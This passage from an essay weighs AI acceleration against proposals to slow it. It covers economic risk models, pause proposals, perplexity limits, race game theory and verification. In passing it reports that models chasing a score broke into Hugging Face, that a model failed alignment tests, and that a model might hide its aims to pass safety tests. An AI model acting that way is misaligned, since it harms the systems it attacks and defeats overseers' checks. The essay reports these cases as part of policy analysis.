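Finally, stopping a technology can do harm, whereas a parked car is usually safe. A halt in share trading prevents people who urgently need money from selling their shares. The Wikimedia Foundation said in *Impact of PHP vulnerabilities on Wikimedia tools and services* (2026) that it tried to keep Wikipedia itself running. But the services it switched off included ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from Wikipedia, and systems its engineers use to test and document software. Australia's cyber-security agency took down its own website, which carried its advice on what to do about the flaws.

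## The case for going faster

People who want technology to advance faster usually start by pointing to the harm that stopping can do. They disagree about who should benefit and whether anyone should direct the process, so "accelerationism" covers views with little else in common.

### Several accelerationisms

The British philosopher Nick Land, who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism and technology as a single runaway feedback loop. In his essay "Meltdown" (1994), he wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future". Land predicted much the same loss of control as Vinge, but welcomed it. He never promised that people would be better off, so anyone who cares about human welfare has little reason to share his enthusiasm.

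Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, two left-wing political theorists, gave the word a different meaning in their "#Accelerate" manifesto (2013). They accused Land of confusing speed with acceleration. To them, speed meant going faster along a course capitalism has already set, as when a company brings out a slightly better phone every year. Acceleration also lets people discover other courses and choose among them. They wanted to use modern logistics and automation to build an economy that needs less human labor.

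Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter in 2022 and spread among Silicon Valley engineers. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued that life and civilisation grow by capturing and dissipating energy, and that people should help this process along. But a forest fire also dissipates energy, so we can't tell from the physics which kinds of growth are worth having.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a more conventional defence in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He borrowed Land's idea of a "techno-capital machine" but expected humans to benefit from it, because technology and markets have already made people much richer and healthier. He thought progress was being held back by several ideas, including talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster). He also wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that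 AI could have prevented, which he called "a form of murder".

The transhumanist Max More, an early reader of Vinge, proposed a more careful rule in 2004. Under his proactionary principle, people who want to restrict a technology should also consider the restriction's drawbacks, including lost benefits, and keep it in proportion to the technology's likely harm. Strong versions of the precautionary principle, by contrast, bar anyone from using a technology until its makers have shown that it is safe.

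More's accounting does not always favour speed. In 1960 and 1961, Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration refused to approve the sedative thalidomide until its distributor supplied better safety data. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. Americans had other sedatives and lost little by waiting, so More's accounting would have supported Kelsey. His position is the easiest of these to defend because it leaves the answer open until someone has weighed the harms and benefits.

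### What a delay costs

The risks and benefits of going faster are easiest to compare when both are counted in lives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day. People will therefore still die if they never build superintelligence, only later. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

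At that rate, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Suppose superintelligence prevented all these deaths from the day it arrived. A year's delay would then cause as many deaths, on average, as raising the risk of immediate extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If safety researchers used the year to lower that risk by two percentage points, the delay would prevent more deaths on average than it caused, but if they achieved nothing, it would cause 62 million deaths.

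Andreessen calls slowing AI a form of murder, but he counts only the deaths that delay would cause. He also assumes that AI would save people quickly, although doctors would still have to test and deliver new treatments. His argument is strongest for medical uses of AI that carry no risk of catastrophe, because delaying them would let people die without making anyone safer.

### How much risk growth is worth

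The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, finds that the answer depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. He measures the well-being u that a person gets from consumption c in a year as

u = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where γ is the degree of risk aversion and ū is a constant that makes being alive better than being dead, which counts as zero. When γ is higher, rich people gain less from further consumption and have less reason to gamble their lives for it. If γ is exactly 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction.

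To find ū, Jones uses estimates of how much Americans pay to avoid dying. These imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times average yearly consumption. If today's consumption counts as 1 and γ is 2, the formula becomes

u = 7 − 1/c

Well-being today is therefore 6. If consumption rises tenfold, well-being rises to 6.9, but it never exceeds 7 however large consumption becomes, so even infinite wealth would make life only one-sixth better. Someone whose consumption would otherwise stay the same should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of death to get infinite wealth, because a six-in-seven chance of 7 is worth the same as a certain 6. Jones's cut-off is half of that, 7.1 per cent, because ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would bring half the gain anyway, once later years are discounted.

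The table shows the highest one-time risk of extinction worth accepting in his model.

| Risk aversion γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption | Growth of 10% and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 1 or less, well-being has no upper limit, and any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use values above 1.

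Longer lives change the results much more than wealth does when γ is 2 or 3. In the last two columns, AI halves the death rate, which raises the average lifespan from 100 years to 200. A very rich person gains little from more money but could still enjoy another century, so most of the case for accepting large risks comes from medicine.

Jones also tried a model in which AI brings 10 per cent growth but adds a risk of extinction each year people use it. If that risk is 1 per cent a year and γ is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years. At 2 per cent a year, they shouldn't start with either value of γ. Jones says he made these risks up, so the main lesson is how much the answer depends on small changes in the inputs.

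Jones's model leaves out safety research, and such research might make it better to wait until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, and in a corrected version of the code, pausing is the best choice in some cases. Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to have children, and on that view all his cut-offs are too high.

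### How long to wait

Bostrom considers only people who are alive now. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would permanently lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the cut-off falls to 33 per cent.

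Those 1,400 years account for much of the difference from Jones. Putting them into Jones's equation, with infinite consumption and γ at 2, gives a cut-off of about 50 per cent. Most of the remaining gap comes from Jones discounting the future and assuming people already live for 100 years.

A choice between now and never is unrealistic, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Some of them die in the meantime. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

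(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. The table gives some of the waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% | Risk now 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
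| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait makes sense when safety research is very fast, because the launch soon becomes safe, or very slow, because people gain little by waiting. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate or slow pace.

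Many of these waiting times are too short, because Bostrom uses too high a death rate. He converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant one in 40, or 2.5 per cent, chance of dying each year. By his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the true rate is 0.75 per cent, because most people with decades left will not die soon. If the risk from launching is 20 per cent now and falls by 10 per cent a year, then with Bostrom's death rate people should launch after eight months, when the risk is about 19 per cent. With the true rate, even allowing for the population growing older, they should wait nine or ten years, until the risk is about 7 per cent.

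In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström raises the more fundamental objection that Bostrom leaves out future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of a few years would harm them very little, so including them favours a much longer wait. Bostrom himself showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile when future generations are counted. Bostrom says he left this view for later work and that his results alone do not support any policy.

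Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept a serious risk of dying soon for a chance to live a thousand years. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, but it shows why a vote would be painful. An 85-year-old with heart disease may have no other chance of a longer life, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for better odds.

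### Crossing a dangerous period quickly

Speed might also reduce the risk of extinction. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with dangers that last as long as a technology exists, such as the danger of nuclear war. A society that takes 30 years to pass through a stage of development with a 1 per cent risk of destruction every year has a 74 per cent chance of surviving. If it develops twice as fast and gets through in 15 years, the chance is 86 per cent.

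Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because any constant yearly risk, however small, makes destruction practically certain in the end. Going back would not help for long either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its state in 1924 and forces people to live through the twentieth century's nuclear standoffs again.

The argument works only if the danger eventually fades. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect it to, for the same reason that Jones's richer people gamble less. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk then rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar curve economists use for pollution. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only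 if γ is above 1.

Hurrying brings a small benefit in their own simulation. With a current risk of about 0.1 per cent a year, humanity has roughly a 65 per cent chance of surviving from now on, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

The result may not hold for dangers that come from developing a technology, such as an experiment that could go disastrously wrong. Society then faces each dangerous step once, however quickly it gets there. If two steps are as dangerous together as one after the other, speed makes no difference. If they are more dangerous together, for instance because engineers can't apply lessons from the first to the second, going faster adds risk. Launching a superintelligence looks more like a development danger of this kind. Bostrom treats it as a single gamble, as does Jones's model of longer lives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find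 that good safety policy can still make speed helpful here, but partly because they assume that one precaution can cover several experiments. That is true of monitoring sewage for new viruses, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

Their argument also assumes that all technologies speed up together. In one of their examples, protective measures improve on a fixed timetable while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. The PHP flaws showed a mild version of this problem. Supporters of defensive acceleration want to speed up protective technologies in particular.

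Finally, people might not respond in time. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a case where a powerful AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is increasing the risk. People may then fail to take the precautions that the falling part of the curve depends on.

In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may well be high. Faster growth makes people richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it they have to trade safety for wealth. This is a good argument against stagnation, but it also means that technology can develop too fast.

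### Learning safety by building

In January 2026, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells many of the chips used for AI, said on the podcast *No Priors* that respected people had done a lot of damage with stories about the end of the world. He argued that these stories scare people away from investments that would make AI both safer and more useful. Huang profits from those investments, but his argument has a precedent in aviation, where engineers made flying safer by building aircraft and studying what went wrong.

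That worked because each crash was small enough to learn from, and people who fear superintelligence doubt that its first failure would be that small. More investment also doesn't automatically mean more spending on safety, since a company can use the same money to make its systems more capable.

Bostrom's case for a late pause is a more careful version of Huang's argument. Until superintelligence is technically possible, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have one, they can test it in confinement and use it in their safety work. Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" at that point, followed by slower progress as researchers run out of easy problems.

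In one of his examples, the real system is five years away and research lowers the risk by 5 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, by another 25 per cent over the following year, and slowly after that. The first 1.3 years of a pause therefore cut the risk nearly in half. The best pause lasts about nine months if the risk at the start of the five years is 20 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent, and a little over two years if it is 80 per cent. He calculates these pauses with the same inflated death rate, so they are probably too short as well.

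If people could also speed up the five years of development, and the starting risk were 20 per cent, they would do best to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before using it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If there were a long delay before the system existed, more people would die, and researchers would spend that time without the system they most needed to study.

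Bostrom assumes the size of the windfall, and nobody can measure it in advance. A pause also has to be safe while it lasts, and the break-in at Hugging Face showed that an AI can do harm during testing, before anyone has decided to launch it.

Tests might not reveal the danger, either. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In the five-year example, when people don't know the risk at the start, such tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lower the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17. Häggström warns that a system that understands its situation might hide its true aims. It would then pass more often than it should, and the tests could lead people to launch too early.

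### Rivals who will not wait

A company that pauses may lose its place to a competitor that doesn't. *AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes Aschenbrenner's fear that China could gain superintelligence first and that authoritarian control might then become permanent. For someone who shares this fear, a slower and safer American project could still make the world more dangerous.

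But this is an argument for staying ahead of a particular rival, not for everyone going faster. If two competitors both double their pace, neither gains on the other, and both have half as long to find mistakes. A leader's discoveries may also help the follower, so a leader who hurries may speed up both.

A lead can help with safety if the leader is willing to give it up. Bostrom thinks the most attractive kind of pause is one in which the front-runner stops to take precautions while it is still ahead. Such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. However, he thinks the current lead is only a few months, and many of the pauses he recommends are longer. The leader would also have to stop just when victory seemed close, after years of telling itself that it must not stop. If two countries were level, Bostrom suggests they could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time.

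Rivalry also weakens the argument for crossing a dangerous period quickly. In an online discussion of an early version of the model, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter objected that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume a single planner who cares about everyone's safety. Two frightened governments could instead spend their growing wealth on more weapons, and the decline in risk that the model predicts might never happen.

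### Brakes and the concentration of power

Many accelerationists fear the people who would have the power to slow AI down more than they fear the technology. Bostrom describes specific ways a pause could go wrong. Governments might exempt national security, which would move AI work from companies to the military, where the public sees less of it. A worldwide ban would need an authority able to monitor every large computing centre, and that authority could become oppressive or refuse to lift the ban. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the ban, AI could also advance suddenly once the ban ended.

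Huang also thinks that companies that ask governments to regulate AI have a conflict of interest, because rules that a large company can easily afford may keep smaller competitors out. A chip-maker that argues against regulation has a conflict of interest too.

Speed can concentrate power as well. Only a few companies can pay for the largest AI systems, and if one of them gained a decisive lead, elections and courts might be unable to restrain it. The danger from brakes also depends on the kind of brake. The Chicago exchange's five-second pause followed a preset rule, and a company that delays its own product needs no new powers. Fear of tyranny is a much better argument against an indefinite global ban than against a short pause with a fixed end.

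This fear also conflicts with the argument from growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies to become safer largely because they will regulate dangerous technologies severely. They warn that their results don't support the view, which Andreessen's manifesto seems to imply, that society should never give up much consumption for safety. An accelerationist who opposes strict regulation even in a much richer world therefore needs another reason to believe the dangerous period will end.

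## The case for brakes, and what a working brake would need

The economist Joseph Schumpeter wrote in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that cars go faster than they otherwise would "because they are provided with brakes". The formula for stopping distance supports this. A driver who first sees a tree from 80 metres away can stop before hitting it at speeds up to about 88 kilometres per hour. With brakes half as strong, the limit falls to about 68.

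Schumpeter defended patents, price agreements and other restraints on competition because he thought companies would make risky investments only if something protected them from rivals for a while. He was not writing about safety, but AI companies that agree to slow down together would also be restraining competition, which may be illegal.

A brake slows development temporarily, unlike a permanent ban. To work, it needs a way to measure speed, a trigger, a way to reduce speed, someone with the authority to use it, and a rule for when to release it. The Chicago exchange's five-second trading pause in 2010 had all five, set in advance. In late 2026, no brake on AI that covered more than one company had all five.

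### Too early to know, too late to change

The basic difficulty, as David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology while it is new but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, they have built too much around it to change it easily. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When traffic and smog turned out to be worse, people had already built their towns and working lives around driving.

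A brake gives people more time between the first evidence of harm and the point where change becomes too difficult, but it helps only if there is evidence to collect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), uses this argument to explain why he wants to slow AI now but thought a pause made little sense in 2023. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous AI. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

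This is a reasonable argument, but it covers only one side of Collingridge's dilemma. Waiting until 2026 made the models more informative, but it also made the companies richer and harder to restrain.

### Joy's proposal to give up some research

Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted people to stop much earlier. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (*Wired*, April 2000), he argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were in some ways more dangerous than nuclear weapons. A bomb requires rare materials and large factories, but a small group might misuse these technologies with little more than knowledge, and the products might copy themselves. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the American decision to renounce biological weapons, which was followed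 by an international convention in 1972.

Kurzweil replied that enforcing such a broad ban would require a totalitarian government, and that the ban would drive the research underground, where the least responsible people would continue it without oversight. He accepted narrower bans, such as one on machines that can copy themselves in the wild.

Joy's precedent, the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, partly supports Kurzweil. The convention had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. But most other countries seem to have kept their word, so the ban reduced the number of places doing this work. Training a leading AI model still takes far more equipment than growing bacteria, which should make a secret AI programme easier to find.

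### From a pause to a request for tools

More than 30,000 people, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, signed an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in March 2023. They asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company that year.

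In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Nobody has the job of deciding when these conditions are met.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,171 employees of AI companies signed in July, asks for much less. The signatories include Amodei, Jack Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. It argues that society may need more time, that competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

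Several signatories added doubts of their own. Two of them thought a brake might be needed but doubted whether it would be ready in time. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to start designing these mechanisms before the government got involved. Micah Carroll of OpenAI worried that work on reducing the risks might not keep up with development.

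### The calls of autumn 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September. He said he wrote it because AI, by helping to build its successors, had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian countries. Alberto Romero writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported him. But Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

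On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement on safety and oversight. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court.

OpenAI had just used a brake of its own. In September it cancelled the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Pointer (2026) notes in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The cancellation was a real setback for OpenAI, but it slowed only the release. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, and a company can still use an unreleased model to help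 build the next one. A brake on recursive self-improvement therefore has to cover how companies use models internally.

Both companies made more specific proposals in November. On the 22nd, Pachocki called for common limits that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. On the 30th, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a full pause as infeasible and undesirable but called for legal speed limits. Anthropic would also delay the start of its next large training run by at least six weeks. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

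| Proposal | Measure | Trigger | Means of slowing | Who applies it | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Comparison with GPT-4 | Immediate | No training of stronger systems | Companies, or governments if they refuse | After at least six months |
| 2025 statement | None | Immediate | No development of superintelligence | Not specified | Scientific consensus and public support |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | A limit not yet chosen | No crossing of the limit | Companies | A safety milestone not yet chosen |
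| Amodei's waiting period | None | Each new frontier model | A wait before using it to build the next | The law | After 60 to 90 days |

### What to use as a speedometer

Governments first tried to measure AI by the computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Computing is an attractive measure because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count.

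The amount of computing used has turned out to be a poor measure of how fast AI is advancing. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, and many used far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*. His colleague Sam McCandlish gave the same figure on X and added that it covers models that advanced the frontier, as 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports. A rule that applied only above 10^26 operations would have missed most of that year's Claude models. If researchers cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a fixed limit allows nine times as much progress after two years as it did at the start.

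Pachocki proposed a different measure, perplexity, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are on text it has not seen. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely fragments. Pachocki says OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at 0.76, which on the same assumption is equivalent to a choice among 2.1.

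This measure does show a change of speed. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. That is better evidence of a break in early 2026 than the Collisons gave for their date. But the data come from one company and a small set of text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it.

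But perplexity does not account for the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve and explaining why it would make a poor limit. He compared the perplexity of several OpenAI models with their scores on a capability index, which combines many benchmarks.

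| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable model in the table. It would also have encouraged companies to rely more on reinforcement learning. Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score by any means, and OpenAI's models were chasing a score when they attacked Hugging Face.

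Comparing companies is even harder, because each splits text into fragments in its own way. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft could report a directly comparable figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model only because it splits text the way OpenAI does and had access to OpenAI's test data.

Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. Each is harder to reduce to one number, but a company would also find it harder to satisfy all of them without slowing down.

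Even an accurate measure of how fast AI is developing does not slow it down. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, concluded in November that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Amodei had called for a slowdown while METR was still working. Anthropic removed much of the detail from the published report because a full account of what had made its research faster could help others speed up.

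### A wait after every new model

Pachocki's limits need a trigger as well as a measure. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that his proposal does not specify the milestone that would let developers go further, how anyone would measure it or who would check. His one example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Because of the response lag, the trigger would also have to come well before the danger.

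Amodei's waiting period avoids much of this because every new frontier model triggers it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training such a model before using it for research on making future models more capable, and that Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic released a new frontier model roughly every 60 days in 2026. If each model were needed to build the next, and no work could overlap, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and a 60- to 90-day wait would lengthen it to 120–150 days. The real effect would be smaller, because engineers can start on a successor with the models they already have. But a legal minimum wait would set a minimum generation time. By Ord's argument, that would rule out infinite growth in a finite time, though not very fast exponential growth.

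The difficulty is in defining the terms. Anthropic's wait exempts safety research, and the company itself decides which research qualifies. Companies could also dispute whether a modest update counts as a new frontier model.

Extra time also helps only if people use it to work on safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that 6 per cent of the computing Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July went to safety work. This figure understates the effort, because safety research often needs less computing than training. UA.News reports that Anthropic has since moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety, security and related work, and that more than a hundred other employees are following.

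### The race as a game

Companies that want to slow down may still race because they do not trust one another. To see why, suppose two companies are in a game where each can pace itself or race. Winning is worth 10, losing is worth 2, and a tie is worth 6 to each. If there is a disaster, both get nothing. The chance of disaster is 5 per cent if both pace themselves, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race.

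If both pace, each can expect 95 per cent of 6, or 5.7. A company that races alone can expect 80 per cent of 10, or 8. The table gives the other results and a second version in which the chance of disaster is 50 per cent if one company races and 60 per cent if both do.

| | Rival paces, lower risk | Rival races, lower risk | Rival paces, higher risk | Rival races, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
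| Company paces | 5.7 | 1.6 | 5.7 | 1.0 |
| Company races | 8.0 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.4 |

With the lower risk, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 3.6, although each would get 5.7 if both paced. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise does not solve it, because each company gains by breaking its promise. A fine of more than 2.3 would solve it, but if inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fine has to be more than 4.6.

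With the higher risk, a company should pace if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will too. Its only reason to race is fear that the rival will race, so reliable inspections might be enough without fines.

The players may also disagree about how much danger racing adds. If it added none, two companies that raced would do as well as two that held back, and a brake would be pointless. A government that believes racing adds no danger will refuse to slow down even if inspections are perfect.

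Real companies have found it hard to commit to slowing or stopping on their own. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, including that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. The first version of the game predicts this choice for a company that expects its rivals to race.

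In "Racing to the Precipice" (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman analysed a race between several teams, each deciding how much safety to give up for speed. They found that adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make the race more dangerous. Knowing how far the other teams have got can also increase the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may cut safety to catch up. Published perplexity curves could have this effect. Inspectors could avoid some of this danger by reporting whether a company had kept to a limit without revealing how advanced its models were.

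### Checking that the brake is on

Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm its six-week delay. Tech Trenches points out that only the company knew the original date, and that it alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to go ahead. The prospectus for its share sale had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, which is some reason to believe the delay is real. But as Mowshowitz notes, the prospectus also says that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

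Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies and giving them the same access as employees, much as some banking supervisors work inside banks. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. He also doubts that audits will matter unless somebody can act on a bad result. Amodei's proposed law would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous.

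Checking another country would be harder, because it could keep evaluators out altogether. Satellites can find a large data centre, but it looks much the same whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. The United States and China have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would help with an accident but could not reveal a secret training run.

### When slowing down together is illegal

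American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce. Chatbot subscribers relied on this when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September. According to the Associated Press, they claimed that public support for a slowdown by the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

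Good intentions may not be a legal defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that believing competition to be dangerous did not justify restraining it. An AI company that says a race would be unsafe is making a similar argument.

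But the law lets each company slow down on its own, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and generally lets competitors lobby together for regulation. If Congress imposed the waiting period, companies would not need an agreement. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could clarify which safety standards companies may discuss, but it probably could not protect an agreement to delay products.

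### Who should have the right to use it

Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that a race for profit makes AI more dangerous. But in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the companies should not police themselves, and observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he called for a slowdown. The leader gains from any rule that preserves the current ranking. Such a rule may still be good, but the leader's interest in it is a good reason to have someone else write it.

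Most Americans seem to want AI slowed down. In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September, 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) also reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Pointer reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said "too fast".

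The break-in and the leaders' warnings may have changed few minds. In February, 63 per cent of Americans already said that AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls worded the question differently and only Pew reports a "not sure" answer, so small differences between their results mean little.

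Someone can think AI is moving too fast without supporting a particular brake or being willing to give up a medicine that AI might have found sooner. There is also little agreement about who should be in charge. In the autumn poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A regulator might do better with fixed rules than with broad discretion, because people would not have to trust its judgement as much.

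### Letting go of the brake

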